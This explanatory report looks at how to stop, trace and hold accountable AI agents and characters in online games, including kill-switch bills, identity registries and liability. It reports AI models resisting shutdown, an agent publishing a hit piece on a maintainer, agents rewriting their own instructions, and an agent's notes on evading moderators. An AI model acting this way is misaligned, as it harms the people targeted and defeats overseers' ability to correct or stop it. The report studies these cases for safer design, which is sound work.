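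Correcting Vader made sense because the fault affected only his speech, and Epic controlled both the game and the character. Shutting him down would have taken him away from every player because a few had tricked him, and it would have rewarded anyone who wanted to end the event.

Thirty minutes is quick for a software change, but a character can say a lot in that time. For illustration, a character that speaks once every ten seconds would say another 180 lines, and 1,000 copies talking at once would say 180,000. Most of those lines would have been harmless. Still, if a character said something worse than a swear word, a studio should mute every copy at once until the fix is in place, which in Vader's case would still have let him fight.

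Whoever makes such a correction should also test it against the original trick and several variations, because a filter for one swear word doesn't stop players from getting the character to spell it letter by letter.

### Stopping a character people are attached to

Nobody had spent years with that Darth Vader. Stopping a character that someone talks to every evening is much more painful, and changing its personality can hurt almost as much. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* describes two cases from outside games. In 2023, users of Replika, an AI companion app, complained that the company had "lobotomized" their partners by preventing erotic role-play. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering its users. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model, but more than 22,000 people signed a petition for its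 return, and some wrote on Reddit that they were grieving or could no longer keep up their daily routines.

Petitions and Reddit posts show that such distress can be severe, and that a small share of users can be a lot of people. But they come from the people who were most upset, so we can't use them to judge how common the distress is or how long it lasts.

PC Gamer expects the same trouble in games, where designers want players to grow fond of characters. While developing Project Neo, an experiment with AI characters, Ubisoft found that one character was behaving too seductively and changed it. This was easy to do before release, but the same change might feel like losing a friend to a player who has spent a thousand hours with the character.

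The host still has to be able to silence a companion immediately if it threatens another player, however much its owner loves it. But the owner's attachment is a reason to freeze the character rather than delete it. A freeze keeps its memory intact, so the owner can get it back once somebody fixes the fault. The Second Life residents whose AI characters Linden Lab discarded had nothing to recover. A person who has read the case should decide later, as a separate matter, whether to delete the character.

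A host should also tell the owner truthfully what happened. A message that the character "has gone travelling" leaves the owner waiting for a return that may never come, even if it would be kinder for a day or two. Before a planned closure, the host can let owners save their conversations, without other people's private remarks. When a character changes, the host can publish what changed and keep the old version available for a while, if that version is safe.

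Attachment also lets people misuse the stop button to hurt a player. They can file false reports against the player's companion, knowing that suspending it will cause more distress than suspending the player's own account. Moderators should check who reported a companion and whether they have a history with its owner before doing more than briefly freezing it.

### Whether an agent would allow itself to be stopped

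In tests, some AI models have tried to resist shutdown by disabling the switch, hiding their motives or copying themselves elsewhere. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* mentions this behaviour as one reason a kill switch could be difficult to build. Two theoretical models describe when an agent would have an incentive to interfere with shutdown and how its designers might remove that incentive.

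#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or leave the switch working and let the person decide. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person, so it can learn something about that from what the person decides.

Suppose Mason is considering whether to demolish an old shed of Ines's. This is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7, because it makes room for the road, and −20 with probability 0.3, because she is fond of the shed. If Mason acts at once, the expected value is

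0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If Mason waits and Ines judges correctly, she allows the demolition when it is worth +10 and stops it when it would be worth −20:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring to Ines is worth 6 more than acting, because she prevents a loss of 20 in three cases out of ten. So an agent that wants what she wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to keep the switch working.

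People make mistakes, though. If Ines makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, she sometimes blocks a good demolition and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × (−20) × *p* = 7 − 13*p*.

With an error rate of 10%, the value is 5.7, still far better than acting alone. The two options are equal when 7 − 13*p* = 1, at an error rate of about 46%, and above that rate Mason would do better to ignore her.

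The result depends heavily on how sure Mason is. If it believed with 99% confidence that the demolition was worth +10, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1*p*. Deferring would then be better only if Ines were wrong less than about 2% of the time. An overconfident agent therefore has an incentive to bypass even a fairly careful supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent certain of its objective has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. Too much doubt is also a problem, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), because a very uncertain robot would wait for the person so readily that it became too inefficient to be useful.

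The game is a poor guide to a shared world in some respects, partly because it has only one person. If the shed were Tom's, Mason could defer faithfully to Ines and still destroy it, because she might value the road more than somebody else's shed. The person pressing the button may also be a vandal, whose choices are no evidence of whether the action is good. The calculation would favour ignoring anyone who is wrong more than 46% of the time, but a host can't let an agent decide which moderators are competent enough to obey.

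Mason's model may not make this calculation either. A language model can generate text expressing uncertainty and then act as if it were certain. The game gives designers a reason to build uncertainty into an agent's objective, but it gives a host no assurance about an agent that has already arrived.

#### Safe interruptibility

The second model concerns agents that learn from rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The designers want it to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing.

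Ignoring travel time, going outside now earns an average of 0.5, which is less than sorting earns. So the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out. An agent on a building server could similarly learn to avoid the districts where moderators are active, or to work mostly at night.

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice with another behaviour, such as standing still. The agent follows the interrupting behaviour with probability θ*I* and its own policy the rest of the time, where *I* is the chance that the current situation calls for an interruption and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still comes close to the best one for the original task despite the interruptions.

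Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice afterwards, even if somebody forces it to stop. The interruption therefore doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going outside. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops make the journey look worse than it is. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

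The proof requires θ to start below 1 and rise towards it, because if the button always worked from the start, the robot might never explore enough to learn the task. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ is 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts the agent's visits to a situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the button works 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable early on, but never perfectly reliable. That may be acceptable in training, but not on the server where Tom has built his castle.

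The result for Q-learning also assumes a limited set of situations that the agent can keep returning to, but some accidents on a building server can't be undone, such as a ruined friendship. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have set the right rewards, whereas Mason may cause trouble because Ines gave it a bad task.

The proof covers what an agent learns from rewards while somebody interrupts it. Most agents built on language models don't update the model while they play, but Mason may keep notes, such as "moderators froze me near the castle, use the back gate". Q-learning doesn't prevent an agent from acting on such a note. A host can keep the stop control on the server and run surprise drills, which at least show whether an agent behaves differently after being stopped.

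### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most developed American proposal on stop controls is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that concerns the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. As of 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

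The bill applies to "covered technology", an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system or one that incorporates it, offers the technology to others (for example, through a hosted service), and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

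Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' summary in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself leaves this to the department, which must consider a graduated scheme that could include slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. Graduated measures would matter a great deal to a game studio, since players are better served by a character, such as a tavern keeper, that responds slowly than by one that doesn't respond at all.

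#### Triggers and orders

The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any one of these would count:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
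- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last trigger does not require a minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that digs somewhere its owner never intended, although any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Excluding minor cases from the final rules would help.

The testing exception may also exclude the incident that prompted the bill. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation with an unreleased OpenAI model, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover it.

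The company, rather than the government, would carry out the order. It would have to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. It would then confirm that it had complied, and the department would check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to court within 60 days of the order.

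A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A trivial violation or technical defect wouldn't count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

#### Why most game operators fall outside it

Most game operators would be exempt because of the revenue test. A studio meets the first condition if it operates a system that incorporates an expensive model, even if it didn't train the model. Offering AI characters to players online probably meets the second. But very few studios earn $500 million a year from the AI technology itself. A company like Epic has far more revenue than that, but most of it comes from selling costumes and other items that don't depend on an AI Vader. A future hit built entirely around AI companions could reach the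 threshold. Ines's personal use of Mason and a volunteer-run chat network would both be exempt.

The bill could still affect games through the companies that supply their models. If the department ordered a provider to shut down a model, every character running on it would stop, including those that had done nothing wrong. A studio should prepare a scripted fallback or a second provider, and test the changeover during a stop drill. The bill wouldn't require the studio itself to have a pause button, a trained moderator or a way to restore Tom's wall.

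#### The Senate proposal

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a similar requirement in his AI Emergency Button Act. Companies selling advanced models in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but they would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate didn't vote on the bill's merits.

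Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for a broad requirement, but the House bill's cost and revenue thresholds address much of it.

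Another proposal is more relevant to a moderator trying to work out which agent to stop. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September 2026, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways to discover and control agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the agency's guidelines would cover how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The sponsors had not yet formally introduced the bill when WLRN described it a week after the announcement.

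## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person

Freezing Mason stops the digging under Tom's gate, but Tom still doesn't know who should fill the hole. To find out, the host has to trace the missing block back to a person. Each step requires a record, and records can be lost in several ordinary ways.

| Step | Record it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing block to account | The server's log of block changes and who requested them | The log omits the account, or somebody has deleted it |
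| Account to running agent | A login record that identifies the agent | Ines plays on the same account, or several agents share it |
| Helper agent to the agent that launched it | A launch record naming both | Each helper logs in under a new, unconnected account |
| Running agent to owner | A registration that the owner has confirmed | The account uses a throwaway email address, or the agent is rented |
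| Owner to instruction | Dated copies of the prompt and messages | The owner deletes them, or the agent rewrites its own instructions |
| Instruction to model provider | The provider's record of the request | The owner switches between providers or runs the model at home |

The server can make the first two records by itself. For the others, the host depends on Ines, any company that runs Mason for her, and the model provider.

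Shared logins can make the second step of the trace fail. On Moltbook, the forum for agents, anyone with an API key (a password for software) could post as any registered agent until a security breach forced the site offline in February 2026, so a post under an agent's name was poor evidence that the agent had written it.

A rented agent's registration should name both the customer and the company that runs it. If Ines pays a company to run Mason, she chooses the agent's task, but only the company can end the process or explain how the software works.

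### The matplotlib case

The best-documented search for an agent's owner took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun asked to add a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh.

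At first Shambaugh knew the account's name and public activity, and that it ran on OpenClaw. Nobody claimed the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. With a reader's help, he collected its GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took the activity pattern as good evidence that software was acting by itself, but the pattern gave no clue to who had launched the agent.

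He invited the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. He proposed that the owner send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the agent without revealing a name.

The owner came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The owner had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The owner said they supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, some of which told the agent to answer people without asking first. The owner denied ordering the attack on the developer or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days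 afterwards and never explained why.

Even then, the trace did not establish the source of the instruction. The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the owner didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered it. There were no activity logs beyond GitHub's. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without the owner directing it, 20% that the owner had directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent.

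A working way to contact the owner would probably have shortened the search most. The owner was reading the agent's reports and replying to them, so a message forwarded by GitHub could have arrived the same day. Some owners would ignore such a message, so a host also needs a deadline. If GitHub had suspended the account after 24 hours without an answer, the agent would have lost about five of those six days. Dated copies of the personality file would also have shown whether the owner or the agent wrote the combative lines.

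Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that a public record would remain. A moderator who bans an agent should likewise block its account but keep the history.

### Identifiers for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools that could make such a search easier. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification attaches verifiable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, called an instance, and can include the linked identity and certified claims. The ID should identify an instance because two copies of Mason may have different owners, memories and permissions.

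Existing identifiers can trace only some of an agent's actions to a responsible person. When Ines lets her agent, Mason, use her account on a service, the service may issue an OAuth token, a digital pass that gives Mason access. The token can link Mason's actions on that service to her account, but it doesn't cover what Mason does elsewhere or the actions of a helper that Mason launches. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can change or serve several people at once. An agent ID could record which agent launched each helper and link the helper's actions to Mason's.

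Identifiers also create risks. Someone could use a stolen ID to make Mason look responsible for damage it didn't cause. If an ID's activity records leak, attackers can work out which agents are worth hijacking and which services they visit. Certificates can also mislead, so a host shouldn't relax Mason's limits just because its profile has a badge. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

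#### The August 2026 workshop

A more detailed design came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, attended by 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry, standards organisations and regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that participants based it on a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The owner registers the agent with a third party, which knows the owner's identity and issues an identifier that doesn't reveal it. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by but lets an authorised person look up who is responsible.

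"Pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier for the same agent. Tom's server might list Mason as K41 and a trading game might list it as P09, so the two hosts couldn't combine their records to track Ines across both services. But neither host would find out that the other had banned Mason unless the registry sent them notice.

The registry would also hold an agent profile listing the models and other components behind the agent, the tests they had undergone, the owner, what the owner had authorised and who had approved it. Checks would depend on the risk. A host might require nothing when Mason walks along a public path, a valid identifier before it builds, and a check of its authorisation before it sells land. A neutral third party could hold sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

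Software can be copied, which complicates registration. If Ines makes five copies of Mason, each needs its own identifier and a record of where it came from. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. On a building server, registering every short-lived helper separately would be excessive. The host could instead accept an extension of Mason's identifier, such as K41-3, for each helper and apply one set of limits to Mason and its helpers together.

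#### What exists and what is proposed

The design wouldn't need a new law or government body, and parts of it could use existing standards. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes some of them. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI software to outside tools and data, has an authorisation framework based on OAuth. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is meant to help agents from different makers find each other and communicate. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, has received proposals for identifying agents and verifying who delegated a task to them.

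| Component | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accounts, OAuth tokens and server logs | In use |
| Declared bots in Second Life and registered apps on Reddit | In use, without showing players the owner |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | Available and still developing |
| Internet standards for agent identity and delegation | Proposals |
| Pseudonymous identifiers with agent profiles and a neutral registry | Proposal from the August workshop |
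| Second Life bots linked to a human's main account | Resident's proposal |

Hadfield and her co-authors call existing efforts early-stage and say the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing. A host who admits agents now has to build a small version of that infrastructure for a single server.

### Linking every bot to a human account

The Second Life proposal by Bumping Pixels is simple enough for such a host to copy. An owner would have to confirm the link to each bot, have payment details on file and pass a short quiz on the terms of service. One owner could have several bots and see them all in a list.

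The quiz would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know the rules. Requiring payment details would make throwaway owner accounts harder to set up, though less so if people used stolen or prepaid cards. It would also exclude residents without a suitable card.

The public link from each bot's profile to its owner's is more troubling. If a resident runs a greeter bot at a support group for survivors of domestic abuse, an abusive former partner who finds the bot could follow the link to her main account and learn which groups she belongs to. Even a less public system has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can expose people to doxxing (the publication of their private details), discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas.

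Most owners can show an account name, as on Mason's label, but a host should let others show a contact button instead. If Ines chose the button, it would work as follows:

1. Tom presses the button and reports the hole. The server attaches the relevant log entries.
2. The moderator sees an owner reference, such as R-5519, and writes to it.
3. The registry looks up the reference and forwards the message to Ines.
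4. Ines answers through the registry, so neither Tom nor the moderator sees her name, email address or main account.
5. If she doesn't answer within 24 hours, the host revokes Mason's login.
6. The registry discloses her legal identity only if the law requires it.

The registry is an attractive target for attackers because one breach would expose every owner. It should store as little personal data as possible, and a small server shouldn't collect passports to settle disputes over in-game walls. Pseudonyms also offer weak protection in a small community, where Tom may recognise Ines from the way she builds roads.

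### The activity log

The invented entry below covers one block that Mason removed from under Tom's gate. The last column shows which fields come from the owner's software and are therefore only claims.

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Server |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 23:41:07 UTC | Server |
| Account | mason_builder | Server |
| Agent identifier | K41 | Registry |
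| Parent agent | None | Owner's software |
| Owner reference | R-5519 | Registry |
| Request | Break the block at (212, 63, −88) | Server |
| Property affected | Tom's plot | Server |
| Permission check | Boundary check timed out; request allowed | Server |
| Approval | None requested | Server |
| Result | One stone block removed | Server |
| Task | "Clear the ground for a road", from the owner at 22:15 | Owner's software |
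| Instruction version | 3, edited by the agent at 23:20 | Owner's software |
| Model | Name, version and provider | Owner's software |
| Provider's request number | 7f20-8841 | Owner's software |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | 9c1e4b | Server |

The entry changes Tom and Ines's argument because it shows that her task didn't mention his gate and that the agent had edited its own instructions 21 minutes before the damage. The server also should have refused the request when its boundary check timed out, so the host is partly at fault. If the log had recorded only "Mason broke a block", Ines would have received all the blame.

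The last field in each log entry is a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody deletes or alters an entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the host should send the latest code to an independent person each day.

The server should also log refusals, since fifty refused attempts on one wall are a useful warning. It needn't log everything the agent sees. If the agent works beside the same player every evening, a full record of its observations would also show what that player did.

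#### How long to keep it and who may read it

Privacy is a better reason than storage for deleting action records quickly, because the records take up little space. If each entry takes 500 bytes and Mason breaks ten blocks a minute all day, the log grows by 14,400 entries, or 7.2 megabytes, a day, and reaches about 650 megabytes over 90 days.

As starting points, a host might keep action entries for 90 days and chat text for 14. It should keep the link between reference and owner until 90 days after the agent's last action, or some of the remaining entries couldn't be traced to an owner. If someone files a report, the host should keep the entries it concerns until any appeal is over.

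Tom should be able to read entries about his own property, and Ines should be able to read Mason's, with other people's private details removed. Moderators need to see more, but the server should record each search they make. Otherwise a curious moderator could use the log to find out where a player spends the night.

### Who has to answer and who may interrupt

Identifying the person behind an agent's action doesn't guarantee an explanation or a repair. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that when actions pass through an opaque chain of agents, platforms and tools, they may remain technically attributable while no one is accountable for them in practice.

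In the matplotlib case, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the agent's attack that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. The site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. As Shambaugh points out, readers knew whom to be unhappy with. The agent also posted an apology, but its attack stayed online without anyone having to answer for that.

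Two terms proposed in March 2026 are useful for planning against this. On Tom's server, an "answerability chain" would identify who must explain and correct each part of Mason's operation. "Interrupt authority" would be the recognised right to stop Mason while it is acting.

| Person | Answers for | May interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, or a stand-in she names | The task, the instructions and supervision | Mason anywhere |
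| Host | Mason's admission, the permission table and the boundary check | Mason on this server |
| Moderator on duty | The decision to freeze Mason or leave it running | Mason on this server, for a short time |
| Model provider | Faults in the model that it knew about or should have found | Ines's use of its model |
| Tom | The honesty of his report | Mason's actions on him and his plot |

Anyone responsible for part of what an agent does should be able to stop that part. But being able to stop an agent doesn't have to make someone responsible for it. Tom, for example, can stop Mason from digging on his plot without becoming responsible for the road. The host should also list whom to contact next if somebody doesn't reply, because Ines may not answer at midnight if she is the only contact.

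### Dividing responsibility

Several people usually contribute to the harm an agent does, and each can blame the others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines this problem using agency law, the rules for when one person acts on another's behalf. The person who delegates the task is called the principal.

If a principal is less likely to be liable the more independently the agent acts, a careless application of that rule would let an owner escape liability by failing to control the agent. The matplotlib owner's very short replies would become a defence, and Ines would be better off never checking on Mason.

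Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Ines could have given Mason a clearer route or kept it offline while she slept. The host could have made the server refuse requests when the check failed, and can restore the blocks with little effort. The model provider can test its model for dangerous behaviour and probably has the most money, but it can't know where Tom's plot ends. It would be fair for the host to restore the blocks in the hole under the gate and for Ines to pay for anything the restoration misses. The provider should share the cost if, for example, it knew the model tended to rewrite its instructions but didn't warn anyone.

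Agency law also makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. "Retaining" fits the matplotlib case well. Even if the owner couldn't have expected the first attack, they knew what the agent had done and chose to leave it running for six days afterwards.

Liability for negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. An owner could always claim that nobody expected the agent to destroy a particular wall. A host can set a stricter rule that holds owners responsible if they could have foreseen the kind of harm, such as damage to other people's houses when they let an agent break blocks nearby.

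Kolt also sees a problem with holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care, though it seems reasonable to expect more of a professional building agent than of a general assistant. Large companies might avoid making specialised agents, leaving them to smaller firms with fewer resources to make them safe.

Kolt's analysis is a limited guide for games. It draws principles from agency law without claiming that the law applies directly to AI agents. Its discussion of liability focuses on those who design, deploy and use agents, while a game's host may only have let one in. Fines and loss of reputation also won't deter software, so any penalty has to reach a person or company.

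Some lawmakers are considering making agents, or companies run by them, legally responsible for their own actions. Argentina's Congress has a bill from President Javier Milei that would allow companies owned by humans and operated by agents, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues see possible benefits, such as being able to sue such a company for breach of contract, but warn that people could use these companies to shift liability away from themselves. Tom, for example, would be worse off suing a company called Mason that had no coins than suing Ines.

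### Appeals and repair

A trace can lead to the wrong person if somebody stole the account holder's login or a detector mistook a fast human builder for an agent. Before imposing a permanent penalty, the host should tell the accused what they are alleged to have done, show them the relevant entries and let them answer. A freeze can stay in place until then if people are at risk.

A moderator who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal within a set time, such as three days. On a server with only two moderators, a trusted host from another server could hear it. The accused shouldn't have to reveal their legal name to appeal. If they claim that somebody stole their account, login times and a change of software are better evidence than a passport.

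If the server deleted its log, the host shouldn't count the missing records against either player. If Ines agreed to keep Mason's instructions and then deleted them after Tom's report, the host can reasonably count that against her. In both cases, Tom should still get his wall back, because repairing it doesn't depend on proving who was to blame.

A targeted rollback can restore the blocks, but Tom may also have lost a day's trading while his shop was closed. The host could compensate him from a small fund that agent owners pay into when they register. The fund would also cover damage by agents whose owners are never found, though careful owners would then be paying for damage caused by careless owners' agents.

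When a host lifts a ban on someone wrongly accused, it should also restore their lost items and rank, remove the accusation from the record that moderators consult, and post a correction wherever the accusation appeared, including on the original message. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. A correction on a separate page would have missed those readers.

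## What controls cost play and creative work

A host could have protected Tom's castle by making Ines approve every block before Mason broke it. Mason would have done nothing while she slept. But Ines joined the server to build, and she would have spent her evenings answering questions about single blocks instead.

She would lose flow, the state of absorbed, uninterrupted engagement in an activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described it in the 1970s after interviewing rock climbers, chess players, dancers and others who worked hard at something for its own sake. They tended to become absorbed when they had clear goals, got immediate feedback and faced a challenge that matched their skill. They became anxious when a task was far beyond their skill and bored when it was far below it.

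Approval prompts interrupt flow most directly, because each one makes the player set aside her own goal to judge the agent's next step. Long delays between an agent's decisions weaken the feedback, because the player can't tell whether her last instruction worked. Labels and boundary lines usually take no more than a glance.

Some controls can support flow. If the server shows where Mason may dig, Ines can give it a clear goal without worrying about the neighbours. If the server refuses a block and shows why, she gets immediate feedback. A rate limit can preserve the challenge for other players, because without one Mason might take a minute to finish a bridge that a beginner had looked forward all week to building.

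*Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026) describes earlier research on a system that draws alongside its user. People switched between treating it as a collaborator and as a tool, and the same functions helped at some points and hindered at others. During a session, a host should therefore let people change how much the agent does.

### The price of asking

Prompts burden some people more than others. Ines chose to launch Mason and gets a road out of it, so it's fair to expect some supervision from her. Tom gets nothing from the road, and every question about it interrupts his own work. If they later build a bridge together with Mason's help, a prompt may interrupt both of them and their conversation about what to build.

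Suppose, for illustration, that Mason takes 120 actions an hour and each prompt costs 20 seconds, including the time to resume.

Asking every time: 120 × 20 seconds = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes of each hour.

Asking about the riskiest 5%: 6 × 20 seconds = 120 seconds, or 2 minutes of each hour.

The difference is greater than it looks from the totals, because a prompt every half minute leaves Ines only ten seconds to herself between interruptions, while six evenly spaced prompts leave her nearly ten minutes at a time.

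| Who stops for the prompts (illustrative) | Every action | Riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ines alone | 40 minutes an hour | 2 minutes an hour |
| Ines and Tom, building together | 80 minutes an hour between them | 4 minutes an hour between them |
| A neighbour who must answer for four such agents | 160 minutes an hour, which is impossible | 8 minutes an hour |

Eight minutes is a lot to ask of a neighbour who launched none of the agents. The server should let neighbours refuse all requests in advance, or collect the requests in a list they can open when they like. The agent can work elsewhere until a neighbour answers.

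The 2-minute figure also depends on picking out the risky actions correctly, which is easier for blocks than for chat.

### Approving without reading

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, so the 40 minutes may not produce the careful supervision that might justify them. The best recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for approval of most commands and file changes by default. Its users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

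That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its normal text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At two prompts a minute, Ines would reach her fiftieth after 25 minutes.

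The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than Ines would be. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent evidence for the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

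Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a separate test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off using auto mode. A game host could use a similar check for speech, but shouldn't rely on one to protect Tom's wall when the server can compare coordinates.

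Constant prompts also make people switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many were broad enough to allow almost anything.

People may keep supervising an agent after they stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.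 That seems plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

In about a third of the interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary, but a question about what to build can help Ines more than a request to approve the next block.

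All these figures concern coding, and Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply elsewhere. The loss of attention probably carries over to games, because it comes from answering the same kind of question repeatedly, but the exact rates probably differ. A player can judge an outlined block faster than a line of code, but may have to do it during a fight. Also, a developer who approves a bad command often damages her own project, whereas Ines could approve the loss of Tom's wall.

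Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. If that share held for Mason, Mason would need about one prompt an hour. The share would be much higher in a world built around conversation, since an agent can't take back what people have heard.

### When an agent offers help

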